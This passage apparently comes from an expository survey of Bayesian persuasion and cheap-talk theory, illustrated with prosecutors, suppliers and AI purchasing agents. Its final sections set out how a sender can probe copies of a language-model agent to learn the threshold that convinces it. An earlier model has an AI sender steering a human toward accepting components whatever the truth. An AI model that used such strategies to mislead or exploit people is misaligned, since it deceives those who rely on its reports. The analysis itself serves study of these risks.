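Without an assumption about how the receiver breaks ties, the sender's equilibrium payoff can take any value from the most it can secure when ties go against it to the height of the envelope. Lipnowski and colleagues credit this result to Wu (2022) and show when the range shrinks to a single value. If there are finitely many states or actions and the prior rules out no state, this happens whenever each action that is optimal at some belief is the only optimal action at some belief. The original judge meets this condition, since acquitting is strictly better below 50% and convicting is strictly better above it. The modified example fails it because neither sentence is ever strictly best.

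When states and actions are both finite, the condition holds for almost all receiver payoffs, meaning that it would fail with probability zero if the payoffs were drawn at random from a continuous distribution. When the condition holds and the sender cares only about the action, as the prosecutor does, the sender also loses little from slightly imperfect commitment. If the chance that the sender can secretly alter the report is small enough, even its worst equilibrium payoff is close to the height of the envelope.

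Gradwohl and colleagues prove that, in finite models, the sender's payoff is robust to tie-breaking exactly when it is robust to small uncertainty about the receiver's preferences. They warn against relying too much on results that hold for "almost all" payoffs, because real institutions do not choose their payoffs at random. In one of their examples, a gatekeeper can approve an application, deny it or forward it to a second gatekeeper, and the institution penalises only wrongful approvals. The gatekeeper therefore approves only when certain, and even then has almost no reason to approve rather than forward. In a job-market example with this structure, the applicant's payoff is 0.5 in the standard model, but it falls below 0.1 if the recruiter likes the applicant's favourite option even slightly less than assumed.

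A purchasing agent that can buy, decline or refer a case to a human would fit this description if its operator penalised only bad purchases. A very slight preference for referring cases could then eliminate most of the supplier's gain from persuasion.

### What the receiver keeps

Persuasion cannot make a Bayesian receiver worse off on average if the receiver knows the scheme and has the right prior. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) gives the usual explanation that the receiver can always ignore the message and take its default action.

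The judge gets only this minimum. When she convicts, she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and otherwise she acquits, so her expected payoff is the same as if she acquitted everyone. This holds for every threshold in the table above if the judge weighs errors according to that threshold. For example, a judge with a threshold of 90% considers a wrongful conviction nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. She wrongly convicts 3.3% of defendants, which she considers as bad as wrongly acquitting the 30% who are guilty.

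Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same result in a market. A firm that controls what customers learn from a trial should design the trial so that some learn for certain that they should not buy and the rest become barely willing to buy. The firm then captures all the benefit that customers would otherwise get from the information.

A receiver with more than two options can do better. When a full order earned the supplier 3, the supplier raised the purchasing agent's belief to 80% in a quarter of encounters. At that belief, the agent expects to gain 4 from either a trial batch or a full order, so its average gain across all encounters is 1, compared with zero if it always declines and 1.4 with full information. When a full order earned the supplier only 1.5, the supplier raised the belief only to 40%, where the agent gains nothing from buying. The agent does better against the supplier that gains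 more from a large order because that supplier has to provide stronger evidence.

In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) ask how much the receiver can gain in a model with an AI sender and a human receiver. The state is a string of n bits. The AI sees the string and commits to a scheme, and the human then guesses every bit. The human wants as many correct guesses as possible, while the AI wants as many guesses of 1 as possible, whatever the truth. For example, the bits could represent n components, each sound (1) or defective (0), and the AI wants the human to accept them all.

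Let R₀ be the number of bits the human expects to get right from the prior alone. Several schemes may be equally good for the AI, so Yachbes and Tardos take the one among them that is best for the human. They prove that the human then expects at most

(n + R₀)/2

correct guesses. Sender-optimal persuasion can therefore close at most half the gap between the human's unaided accuracy and perfect accuracy. Since the human can always get at least half the bits right on average, this is never more than 3/2 of R₀.

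The proof starts from a conflict of interest on each bit. Add 1 if the human's guess is correct and another 1 if the guess is 1. The total can reach 2 only if the true bit is 1, and is at most 1 if the true bit is 0. Summing over all bits and averaging, the human's payoff R and the AI's payoff S satisfy

R + S ≤ n + P

where P is the expected number of 1s in the string. The more the AI can secure for itself, the less is left for the human.

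Yachbes and Tardos show that the AI can achieve a lot with a scheme that is always available, though not always optimal. The AI draws a second string at random from the prior and shows the human both strings without revealing which is real. If they differ, the human considers them equally likely to be real. Any bit that is 1 in either string then has at least a 50% probability of being 1, so the human guesses 1, with ties broken in the AI's favor. If a bit has prior probability p of being 1, the human guesses 1 with probability 2p − p².

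The most the AI could achieve on that bit is the p/q limit with a threshold of 50%, which is 2p if p is at most one half and 1 otherwise. The value 2p − p² is at least halfway from p to this limit. Let M be the sum of these limits over all bits. Then the AI's best payoff is at least (M + P)/2, so by the inequality above, the human gets at most n − (M − P)/2. The difference M − P equals n − R₀, the expected number of errors the human would make without a message, and substituting this gives the bound.

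The bound is an upper limit on the human's benefit. Despite the paper's title, it doesn't guarantee the human more than R₀. For the judge, who in effect guesses one bit with R₀ = 0.7, the limit is 0.85, but she gets only 0.7.

If the bits are independent, the human gains nothing, however many bits there are. The AI can treat each bit as the prosecutor treats a defendant and reach the limit M, which leaves the human with exactly R₀. If the bits are weakly dependent, so that every string is at least 1 − η times as probable as it would be with independent bits, the human gains at most ηn correct guesses. With ten bits and η = 0.1, that is at most one extra correct guess.

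Stronger correlations can help the human because a message about one bit also carries information about others. Yachbes and Tardos construct a prior that allows only six of the possible six-bit strings. Five of the bits are equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the other is 1 with probability 40%, so the human expects 3.1 correct guesses without help. The AI can get at most five guesses of 1 on average, and one scheme that achieves this gives the human 3.9 correct guesses, a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26. The best general ceiling therefore lies between 39/31 and 3/2, and Yachbes and Tardos leave its exact value open.

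However, the AI has no reason to prefer that scheme. If it sends no message and the human breaks ties in its favor, the human guesses 1 on the five evenly balanced bits. This gives the AI its maximum of five, the same as under the informative scheme, but the human gets only 3.1 bits right.

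## What the sender loses without commitment

The prosecutor's 60% conviction rate depends on his duty to report whatever his investigation finds. Without that duty, he could learn whether the defendant is guilty and then tell the judge anything he liked, and she could not check it. If she convicted whenever he said "guilty", he would say it about every defendant. The word would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, so her belief in the defendant's guilt would stay at 30% and she would acquit.

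Changing the wording of his messages doesn't help the prosecutor. He wants a conviction whatever the truth is, so if one message led to conviction more often than another, he would never send the weaker one. Every message he sends must therefore give him the same chance of a conviction. The judge's posteriors average to 30%, so at least one of those messages leaves her belief in the defendant's guilt at 30% or below, where she acquits for certain. Since the chance of conviction is the same after every message, it is zero after all of them. Kamenica and Lin note in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* that this is the only equilibrium outcome.

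Without commitment, the prosecutor can't mislead the judge, but he also can't make her believe a true report of guilt. He therefore can't convict even the 30% of defendants who are guilty, all of whom would be convicted if the investigation always revealed the truth. The judge loses nothing, because the prosecutor's best scheme with commitment left her no better off than acquitting everyone.

In a "babbling" equilibrium, the receiver ignores every message. Every cheap-talk game has one, because a sender that is ignored has no reason to be informative. Some games also have better equilibria.

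### Senders that partly want what the receiver wants

Suppose a purchasing agent wants to order the right number of units, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The supplier knows this number and wants the agent to order 10 more. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual order and its ideal order. If the agent took the supplier's exact figures at face value, the supplier would add 10 to the right number. If the agent subtracted 10 to correct for this, the supplier would add 20.

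But the supplier can credibly say whether the right amount is above or below 30. The agent then orders 65 or 15, the midpoints of the two ranges. When the right amount is exactly 30, the supplier would like an order of 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it doesn't care which message it sends. It prefers the order of 15 when the right amount is smaller than 30 and the order of 65 when it is larger, so it never wants to lie.

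Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that under standard assumptions the sender in every equilibrium in effect reports only which of several ranges the state lies in. With a bias of 10 units, the supplier can distinguish at most two ranges. A bias of 5 allows three, and a bias of 25 or more allows only babbling. Crawford and Sobel also showed, under further assumptions, that the receiver does better as the sender's preferences get closer to the receiver's, provided both sides coordinate on the equilibrium with the most ranges. Under commitment, by contrast, the judge got worse information from a prosecutor whose preferences were closer to hers.

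An unreliable channel can help communication when the sender cannot commit. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) recall an example by Myerson in which the sender uses a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time and releases it in only one of two states. A receiver that sees no pigeon cannot tell whether it got lost or was never sent, and this doubt makes communication possible where reliable messages would fail. In the model of the biased supplier, they prove that a small amount of random transmission error can raise welfare for almost every size of bias.

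### The quasiconcave envelope

The prosecutor wants the same outcome in every state, as does a supplier that wants a sale whether or not its component is sound. Lipnowski and Ravid solved this case in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (2020), using a method related to concavification. A sender with commitment can join any two points on the graph of its payoff against the receiver's belief. Without commitment, all its messages must give it the same payoff, so it can join only points of equal height.

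The sender's best payoff from cheap talk is the height of the quasiconcave envelope at the prior. This envelope is the lowest quasiconcave curve that lies on or above the payoff graph. With two states, a curve is quasiconcave if it never falls and then rises again, so filling each valley in the graph up to the lower of its two sides gives the envelope.

The prosecutor's graph steps up from 0 to 1 at a belief of 50% and never falls, so its quasiconcave envelope is the graph itself. At the prior of 30%, that envelope has a height of 0 and the concave envelope has a height of 0.6, so commitment is worth 0.6 to him. The supplier that could sell a trial batch or a full order also gains nothing from cheap talk, because its payoff never falls as the agent grows more confident. The same is true of any sender when there are two states and its payoff never falls as the receiver grows more confident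 of one of them.

In Lipnowski and Ravid's think tank example, the sender's payoff does have a valley. A lawmaker can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or keep the status quo. One reform is good and the other is bad, each is equally likely to be the good one, and the lawmaker passes a reform only when at least 75% sure that it is good. The think tank earns 2 if reform 2 passes, 1 if reform 1 passes and 0 otherwise. Its payoff is therefore 1 when the lawmaker's belief that reform 2 is good is at most 25%, 0 when it is between 25% and 75%, and 2 when it is at least 75%. Filling the valley gives an envelope of height 1 at the prior of 50%, where the think tank would earn nothing by staying silent.

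The think tank would not stay honest, because if the lawmaker trusted its advice, it would do better to recommend reform 2 every time. Instead, it recommends reform 2 whenever that reform is the good one, and also a third of the time when reform 1 is. This recommendation leaves the lawmaker exactly 75% confident that reform 2 is good, and therefore indifferent between passing it and keeping the status quo. The lawmaker passes it half the time, so the think tank earns 1 on average. A recommendation of reform 1 is always true, so the lawmaker follows it and the think tank again earns 1. Since both messages earn the same, the think tank has no reason to prefer either.

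With commitment, the think tank would send the same messages with the same probabilities and earn 5/3. The gain comes entirely from the lawmaker being able to follow every recommendation of reform 2. Without commitment, the lawmaker has to reject half of them to keep the think tank from overusing them. In *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives*, Steg, Garashli and colleagues (2024) give the lawmaker a payoff of 4 for the right reform, 0 for the wrong one and 3 for neither. The lawmaker therefore averages 10/3 with or without commitment, compared with 3 without advice.

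Lipnowski and Ravid show that cheap talk can give the sender a target payoff above what it would get by staying silent exactly when some signalling scheme gives it at least that payoff after every message. The messages in such a scheme may yield different payoffs, which would tempt the sender to send only the best ones. The general proof removes this temptation by making each message that yields more than the target less informative until its payoff falls to the target. This method can't raise a lower payoff to the target, so the message with the lowest payoff sets the limit on what the sender can get.

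Cheap talk becomes more useful when the sender has several things to offer. Lipnowski and Ravid consider a seller with several products that wants to sell one of them and doesn't care which. The buyer's values for the products are independent and follow the same distribution, and the buyer also has an outside option that the seller cannot observe. In the seller's best equilibrium, it truthfully says which product is best. If all the values and the outside option are uniform between 0 and 1, this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 with two products, and to 10/11 with ten. The advice is credible because every recommendation is equally likely to lead to a sale, so the seller gains nothing by lying. If one product paid a higher commission, the seller would have a reason to recommend it even when another was better.

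Equilibria that rest on exact indifference look fragile, so Steg and colleagues studied what happens when the sender's preferences depend very slightly on the state. If an equilibrium must survive every such small change, only the payoffs available without communication remain. If it only has to survive some open set of arbitrarily small changes, the think tank's best payoff of 1 remains, but every payoff between 0 and 1 is ruled out. They prove that with two states, the sender's best cheap-talk payoff always meets this weaker requirement.

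### Commitment that sometimes fails

A sender with partial commitment announces a scheme but may be able to tamper with the result. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models this with the sender's credibility, which is the probability that the message follows the announced scheme. Otherwise, the sender sees the state and sends whatever message it likes. The receiver cannot tell which has happened.

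Suppose the prosecutor can tamper with the result with probability 1 − x, where x is his credibility. He reports an incriminating result whenever he can tamper, so at least a share 1 − x of innocent defendants look guilty. The judge convicts only if that share is at most 3/7. If x is 4/7 or more, he can still convict 60% of defendants by announcing an investigation that falsely incriminates fewer people, so that the total share with tampering stays at 3/7. At exactly 4/7, the announced investigation reveals the full truth, and all the false incrimination comes from tampering. Below 4/7, the judge acquits everyone even if the announced investigation is perfectly honest, so the conviction rate drops from 60% to zero.

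For a receiver with prior p and threshold belief q, the lowest credibility that works is

(q − p) / [q(1 − p)]

which Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, derive for the same kind of problem. A judge with a threshold of 90% requires credibility of about 95%. The purchasing agent with a prior of 20% requires 75% if its threshold is 50%, and about 97% if its threshold is 90%. A demanding receiver is thus hard to persuade in two ways, since it also tolerates much less tampering.

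The loss of credibility can even help the receiver. In Lipnowski and colleagues' main example, a head of state wants a firm to invest and commissions a report on the economy from the central bank. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm invests 2 if it is at least 75% sure the economy is good, nothing if it is at least 75% sure the economy is bad, and 1 otherwise.

| Credibility of the bank | Best average investment the leader can get |
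|---|---|
| 75% or more | 1.5 |
| From 66.7% to 75% | Twice the credibility, so 1.33 to 1.5 |
| Below 66.7% | 1 |

With full credibility, the leader commissions a vague report that leaves the firm's belief at 75% or 25%, and the firm's expected profit stays at 1/4, the same as without a report. When credibility falls to two thirds, only a fully revealing report can persuade the firm to invest 2, and the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3. Just below two thirds, the leader can do no better than say nothing.

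Such sudden collapses are common. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that a collapse occurs for some prior and some level of credibility unless revealing the truth would always give the sender its favourite outcome. But collapses almost never occur at full credibility.

How much the sender loses depends largely on which step the commitment covers. *Information Design in Cheap Talk* (Lyu and Suen, 2022) studies senders that commit to how they will investigate but remain free to misreport what they find, as a biased think tank might. If the sender's preferences do not depend on the state, the possible outcomes are the same as under ordinary cheap talk. For example, a prosecutor who ordered a forensic test in public but read the result in private would still win no convictions, because the prosecutor could misreport the result.

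### When commitment is worth nothing

Kamenica and Lin found that, barring coincidences among the payoffs, a sender gains from commitment exactly when the best committed scheme has to randomise, that is, to send different messages in the same state. The prosecutor's scheme does this when the defendant is innocent.

Suppose the best committed scheme sends one message in each state. If the sender preferred, in some state, the action that another message leads to, it could occasionally send that other message in that state. The receiver strictly prefers its action after each message, so a small enough change would not alter what it does, and the sender would be better off. Since the scheme was already the best one, no such state exists. The sender therefore has no reason to deviate after learning the state, and it needs no commitment to follow the scheme.

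Instead of randomizing, a sender can base its message on a detail that is irrelevant to everyone. Kamenica and Lin describe a school that grades students for employers, where a grade that depends on a student's middle name works just as well as a random one. If the school gains from binding itself to a grading curve or a cap on average grades, then the grading scheme it would most like to commit to gives different grades to students who are alike in every relevant respect.

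They also asked how often commitment is worthless. If the payoffs of both sides are drawn independently and uniformly, and the receiver has |A| actions, the share of cases is at least

1 / |A|^|A|

and it approaches this value as the number of states grows. That is 1/4 for two actions, 1/27 for three and 1/256 for four. Take all the states in which the sender's favourite action is a particular one, and suppose the receiver learns only that the state is among them. By symmetry, the chance that the receiver likes the same action best is 1/|A|. If this holds for all |A| actions, the sender can simply ask for what it wants in every state, and the receiver will comply.

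These shares describe randomly drawn preferences, which include many senders whose interests happen to match the receiver's. For a sender that wants the same outcome in every state, such as a supplier that always wants a sale, Lipnowski and Ravid prove a stronger result. With finitely many states and actions, for almost every prior, such a sender either gets its favourite outcome through cheap talk or does strictly better with commitment.

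### Evidence the sender can withhold but not fake

Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, traces the theory of verifiable evidence to Grossman and Milgrom, who studied it separately in 1981.

Their argument is known as unravelling. Suppose a component's durability score is 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100, each equally likely. The supplier can prove the score or stay silent, and it earns more when the agent expects a higher score. If every supplier stayed silent, the agent would expect 60, so suppliers with 80 or 100 would prove their scores. Silence would then mean 20, 40 or 60, with an average of 40, so a supplier with 60 would prove its score too. That leaves 20 and 40, with an average of 30, so a supplier with 40 also does better by proving its score. Only a supplier with 20 has no reason to prove its score, so the agent takes silence to mean 20.

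In the trial example, this argument implies that the prosecutor wins a conviction in 30% of cases. He proves guilt when he can, and the judge acquits when he doesn't. Verifiable evidence raises his conviction rate from zero under cheap talk, but only by making him reveal everything. He would do better if he could commit to withholding proof. He could promise never to prove guilt and to prove innocence for four in seven innocent defendants. The judge would then see a 50% chance of guilt whenever he stayed silent, and she would convict in 60% of all cases, as before.

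Unravelling stops early if the sender loses something by disclosing. Suppose a supplier gives up the equivalent of 15 points of expected durability to prove its score. A supplier with a score of 40 would then end up with 25 by disclosing and 30 by keeping quiet along with the worst supplier, so it keeps quiet. Suppliers with scores of 60 or more still disclose.

It also stops if the supplier may have no evidence. Suppose disclosure is free, but half of all suppliers have no score to show, whatever their quality. Suppliers with a score of 20 or 40 can stay silent and look the same as those with none. The agent then expects about 51 from a silent supplier, so a supplier with a bad component gains far more from silence than in the previous case. To treat silence as bad news, a receiver has to know that the sender had evidence to disclose.

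Receivers must also be sceptical enough to draw the inference. Fréchette and colleagues cite field studies in which unravelling failed for nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene grade cards. They also cite a laboratory study by Jin and others in which senders disclosed too little because receivers were not suspicious enough of silence.

### A laboratory test

Fréchette and colleagues tested commitment and verifiability together on 384 undergraduates at New York University. A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. The prior probability of red was therefore 1/3, and the threshold belief was 1/2.

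The sender first chose a rule for which message to send for each colour, and the receiver saw this rule. The sender then learned the colour and could secretly revise the rule. The computer used the original rule with a probability of 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the group. All senders could send an empty message. In half of the groups they could also report any colour, and in the other half they could report only the true one. Each subject kept one role for 25 paid rounds, with a new random partner each time.

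The researchers measured how informative the messages were by the correlation between the ball's colour and an ideal Bayesian's guess. A value of 1 means the messages reveal the colour, and 0 means they are useless.

| Commitment | Verifiable: predicted | Verifiable: observed | Unverifiable: predicted | Unverifiable: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
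| 100% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

As the theory predicts, commitment made unverifiable messages more informative and verifiable ones less so. With unverifiable messages and 80% commitment, the rules that senders announced had an average correlation of 0.43, compared with 0.02 for their secret revisions. Receivers responded more to the announced rule when commitment was stronger. With full commitment, they guessed red about 40 percentage points more often when the announced rule made red the more likely colour than when it did not. With 20% commitment, the difference was 6 points.

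The effect sizes fit the theory less well. Under full commitment, verifiable and unverifiable messages should have been equally informative, but the verifiable ones were more than twice as informative. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to "commitment blindness", in which some senders acted as if they had no commitment. These senders revealed everything when they could not lie, and said "red" whatever the truth when they could. They were students in a 100-minute session. A model trained over many rounds to maximise its success may learn to exploit commitment better than they did. Verifiability would then protect the receiver less than it did here.

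### Which case a conversation with an AI resembles

Inspectable code comes closest to giving an AI sender commitment. If a supplier's sales agent runs on fixed software that the purchasing agent can test on known good and bad components, the purchasing agent can measure the software's error rates. A published policy commits the sender only to the extent that someone enforces it. With a prior of 20% and a threshold of 50%, the purchasing agent should ignore the supplier unless at least 75% of the supplier's messages follow the policy.

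Reputation is a weaker substitute for commitment. Lipnowski and Ravid cite a result by Best and Quigley that a long-lived sender facing a succession of short-lived receivers can credibly use only schemes that do not randomise, unless a suitable mediator stands between them. The prosecutor would then get only the 30% conviction rate he gets by revealing the truth. Kamenica and Lin point out that a school would also gain some commitment if an employer saw the grades of all the school's applicants. In the same way, an operator that logs every message from a supplier can notice that 90% of the supplier's components "passed" when only about 20% are sound.

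An anonymous sender has none of these, and its unverifiable claims are cheap talk, as are the messages in Cheng and You's training environment. If a rational receiver knows that such a sender always wants it to accept one particular claim, the sender's messages should not change its beliefs at all.

A receiver is in danger when it treats cheap talk as if it came from a committed sender. Suppose the purchasing agent believes that the supplier has committed to its best scheme, which is to report "passed" for every sound component and a quarter of the defective ones. An uncommitted supplier can then say "passed" every time, and the agent will buy every component, even though 80% of them are defective. A receiver that understands its sender would accept at most a quarter of the defective ones.

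## Priors the sender does not share, does not know or can set

The supplier's best scheme, which is to report "passed" for every sound component and a quarter of the defective ones, suits only an agent with a prior of 20% and a threshold of 50%. The supplier can expect sales in 40% of encounters only if it also believes that 20% of its components are sound. A sender may think the receiver's prior is wrong, may not know what that prior is, or may be able to change it by choosing different words.

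### When the two sides disagree

*Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) works out what a committed sender can achieve when the sender and receiver have different priors and each knows the other's. Suppose a purchasing agent gives a new component a 10% chance of being sound and will buy if the chance reaches 50%, while the supplier puts the chance at 30%. Neither treats the other's prior as evidence, and they agree on how often sound and defective components pass a test.

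A message multiplies both sides' odds by the same likelihood ratio. The agent starts at odds of 1:9 and the supplier at 3:7, so the supplier's odds are 27/7 times the agent's, and they stay 27/7 times the agent's after every message. Anyone who knows the two priors can therefore calculate one side's posterior from the other's without knowing which test the supplier ran. With more states, the receiver's posterior for each state is proportional to

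sender's posterior × (receiver's prior / sender's prior)

Alonso and Câmara prove that a scheme can produce any pattern of beliefs that obeys this rule, as long as the sender's posteriors average to the sender's prior. Disagreement therefore gives the sender no new ways to shift the receiver's beliefs, but it changes how often each side expects each result.

To reach 50%, the agent needs a likelihood ratio of 9, so the supplier should pass every sound component and one in nine defective ones. The two sides then expect "passed" with these frequencies:

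agent: 0.1 + 0.9/9 = 20%

supplier: 0.3 + 0.7/9 ≈ 38%

The agent's figure is the p/q limit, which holds because a Bayesian expects its posteriors to average to its prior. The supplier has no reason to expect the agent's posteriors to average to the agent's prior. It expects the agent to end up at 50% in 38% of encounters and at zero otherwise, which averages to 19%, almost twice the agent's prior.

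*Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2020) shows that this pattern is general. When there are two states, each side expects information to move the other's average belief towards its own prior, but never past it, and expects a more informative test to move it further. The supplier expects full disclosure to bring the agent's average belief to 30%. The agent expects the supplier's scheme to lower the supplier's average belief from 30% to 16%.

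How often the agent actually buys depends on how many components are sound, which neither prior determines. Whichever prior is right, false claims can get the agent to buy at most one in nine defective components.

### Gains that a common prior would rule out

The supplier in the earlier example earns the same amount on every unit and faces an agent that orders in proportion to its belief. With a common prior, the supplier cannot expect to earn more from any scheme than from silence. If the agent's prior is 10% and the supplier's is 30%, the supplier expects to triple its average order by revealing everything. If the priors were swapped, it would expect any informative test to reduce its orders and would stay silent.

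Alonso and Câmara show that, once there are three states, a sender should sometimes inform a receiver that is already too optimistic. In their example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to put as much effort as possible into a new policy, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects from the policy.

| Benefit of the policy | Politician's prior | Bureaucrat's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 10% |
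| 1.5 | 10% | 40% |
| 2 | 5% | 50% |

The bureaucrat expects a benefit of 1.7 and the politician only 1.1, so she expects full disclosure to cut his effort from 1.7 to 1.1 on average. She does better with a pilot study that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, his effort falls to 1.5. If it isn't, he knows the benefit is either 1 or 2, considers 2 five times as likely, and raises his effort to 1.83. She gives this second result a 90% chance, so she expects his effort to average 1.8. He gives it a 60% chance, so he expects his effort to average 1.7, the same as without the study.

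The politician gains because she is more confident than the bureaucrat that the result will favour her. Alonso and Câmara prove that a study that benefits the sender exists for almost every pair of priors if there are at least three states, the receiver's action depends only on its expectation of some quantity, and the sender's payoff varies smoothly with that action. This holds even if the sender wants the receiver to do as badly as possible. They suggest that this explains industry-funded research, which Kamenica and Gentzkow's lobbying example had left puzzling. A lobbyist who disagrees with a politician will usually want a study that reveals part of the truth.

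These gains are expected values under the sender's prior. Alonso and Câmara take no position on the true probabilities, and if the bureaucrat's prior is accurate, the pilot study leaves average effort at 1.7. Disagreement gives senders more reasons to supply information, but it doesn't relax any of the limits for a receiver whose prior is accurate.

### Senders that do not know what will convince the receiver

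A sender who is slightly unsure of the receiver's threshold can usually aim for a slightly higher belief, which also works when a judge breaks ties against the prosecutor. If the prosecutor knows only that the judge's threshold is between 49% and 51%, aiming for 51% lowers his conviction rate by at most 2.4 percentage points compared with knowing the threshold exactly.

Gradwohl and colleagues give a general condition for this remedy to work. The sender loses little from small errors about the receiver's payoffs exactly when it has an optimal scheme that relies only on actions the receiver would choose over a full range of beliefs, not just one. If the receiver has two identical options, the sender must also not care which it picks. Even when this condition holds, no single margin of error is safe for every problem. However much loss the sender will tolerate, some problems require it to know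 the payoffs with arbitrarily high precision.

When the remedy fails, the sender's loss depends heavily on how she plans. In a job-market example, an applicant has a 50% chance of being qualified and values a long-term contract at 1 and a short-term one at 0.1. She doesn't know whether the recruiter would ever offer the long-term contract. If she plans for the worst case, she aims for the short-term contract and gives up at least 0.4 if the long-term one was available. She always gives up less than 0.1 if she reveals everything.

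The sender does worse when it is more uncertain. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion*, consider a sender that wants a receiver to adopt something and knows the prior but not the receiver's payoffs. They measure the sender's regret, which is the gap between its success rate and the rate it could have achieved had it known those payoffs, for the receiver that makes this gap largest.

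If the sender knows nothing about the receiver's payoffs, the smallest regret it can guarantee is 1/2 with two states, and this minimum approaches 1 as the number of states grows. The sender has to mix good states with mediocre ones to get them accepted, and almost any mixture will fail if the sender can't tell which state the receiver likes and which ones the receiver can't tolerate. But if the sender knows only how the receiver ranks the states, it can keep its regret to 1/e, about 37 percentage points, however many states there are.

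The prosecutor knows the ranking, since any judge would rather convict the guilty than the innocent. To minimise his regret, he should choose at random what share of defendants to incriminate, from 37% to 100%, with lower shares more likely. A judge with a threshold of 50% then convicts 23% of defendants on average, compared with 60% if the prosecutor knew the threshold. A judge with a threshold above 82% never convicts.

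Against the 50% judge, the prosecutor would have done better by revealing the truth, which convicts 30% of defendants. The random scheme does worse here because it also guards against losing the convictions available from lenient judges, who would convict almost everyone. A sender that can commit can always fall back on full disclosure, which works on any receiver that acts when certain. Hiding how strict a receiver is can therefore deprive the sender only of false successes, such as convictions of innocent defendants.

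Other models make the sender still more cautious. Kosterina studies a sender that plans for the worst prior the receiver might have. For example, a drug company might know only a lower limit on the regulator's confidence in a drug. In *Persuasion with Ambiguous Receiver Preferences* (2021), an adversary sees the sender's scheme and then picks the probabilities of the receiver's possible preferences.

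### Secret thresholds and random ones

Babichenko and colleagues point out that a sender that knows the distribution of the receiver's threshold, but not its value on a given day, still faces the standard problem. The sender's payoff at each belief is the probability that the receiver acts at that belief, and the sender can apply concavification as before. The table shows the results for a purchasing agent with a prior of 20%.

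| Agent's threshold | Belief the supplier aims for | Purchases | Defective components bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| 75% | 75% | 26.7% | 8.3% |
| Drawn afresh each time, evenly between 50% and 100% | 100% | 20% | None |

The random threshold, which averages 75%, protects the agent far better than a fixed threshold of 75%. At a belief of 75%, the agent with the random threshold buys only half the time, so the supplier would make 13.3% of its possible sales by aiming for that belief, compared with 20% by revealing everything. With two states, full disclosure is the supplier's best scheme if the agent's chance of buying is never higher than its belief that the component is sound.

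This protection holds even if the supplier knows exactly how the agent draws its threshold. Its drawback is that when honest evidence is imperfect, the agent will turn down a fifth of the components it considers 90% likely to be sound.

### What a sender can learn by trying

A secret, fixed threshold protects the receiver only until the sender finds it. With two states and two actions, a supplier selling to an AI agent needs to know only the likelihood ratio at which the agent starts to buy. That ratio is 9 for an agent with a prior of 10% and a threshold of 50%, and also for one with a prior of 50% and a threshold of 90%, so the supplier does not need to tell them apart.

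The supplier can find this number by trial and error. It commits to passing half of its defective components and sees whether the agent buys after a "passed" result. If the agent buys, the supplier tries three quarters next, and otherwise a quarter. Each "passed" result halves the remaining range, so ten of them locate the highest share the agent will tolerate to within a tenth of a percentage point.

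Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue*, extend this idea to any finite number of states and actions. Their sender knows neither the prior nor the receiver's payoffs and sees only what the receiver does. Over T rounds, the sender's total loss compared with the best scheme grows roughly as √T, so the average loss per round roughly halves each time the number of rounds quadruples. They prove that no method can improve on that rate. Their method avoids estimating the prior and the payoffs separately, because a small error in either could make the sender overlook one of the receiver's possible responses.

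The receiver's private information is harder to learn. Suppose the purchasing agent, with a prior of 20% and a threshold of 50%, runs its own test, which passes two thirds of sound components and one third of defective ones. This test alone never leads to a purchase, since a pass raises the agent's belief only to 33%. But to be sure of a sale, the supplier now needs a likelihood ratio of 8 instead of 4, because the component may have failed the agent's test.

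| Situation | Purchases | Defective components bought |
|---|---|---|
| Agent has no test of its own | 40% | 25% |
| Agent has a test the supplier doesn't know about | 20% | 8.3% |
| Agent has a test the supplier knows about | 30% | 12.5% |

Learning about the test lets the supplier recover everything it lost by not knowing about it. The supplier still sells only half as many defective components as it would if the agent had no test, because the agent has evidence of its own.

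Vurankaya and Topcu (2026), in *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers*, show how a sender can learn about a receiver's private source of information without observing it. The sender tries schemes that produce different beliefs and records how often the receiver takes each action in each state. As the belief rises, this frequency jumps each time another possible private result becomes too weak to change the receiver's mind, and the sender can infer how common that result is from the size of the jump. Over T rounds, the sender's total loss grows roughly as T to the power 3/4, so halving the average loss per round takes about sixteen times as many rounds.

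The method requires a receiver with two actions and a private source of evidence that never changes. The sender must know the prior, both sides' payoffs and how many results the source can give. It must also see the true state after committing to its scheme. Vurankaya and Topcu cite a 2026 result by Bollini and others that such learning is generally impossible in a related class of games, where the sender sees only actions. Vurankaya and Topcu's sender succeeds because the state it observes is correlated with the receiver's private evidence. Computing the final scheme can take exponential time.

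Language models are unusually exposed to this kind of learning. A human buyer meets a supplier a limited number of times and may remember earlier attempts. Copies of one model have the same weights, so a supplier can experiment on one copy and use the results on all the others. A copy that starts each conversation afresh has no record of the experiments. Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025) note in *Information Design with Large Language Models* that when someone has delegated a decision to a language model, a sender can find out what the model believes by querying it.

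The supplier's copy of the agent may still differ from the agent the supplier has to persuade, which may have confidential instructions or test results in its context. If these stay the same across encounters, the supplier may be able to learn their effects from the agent's purchases. Evidence and random draws that are new in each encounter remain useful to the agent however many experiments the supplier runs.

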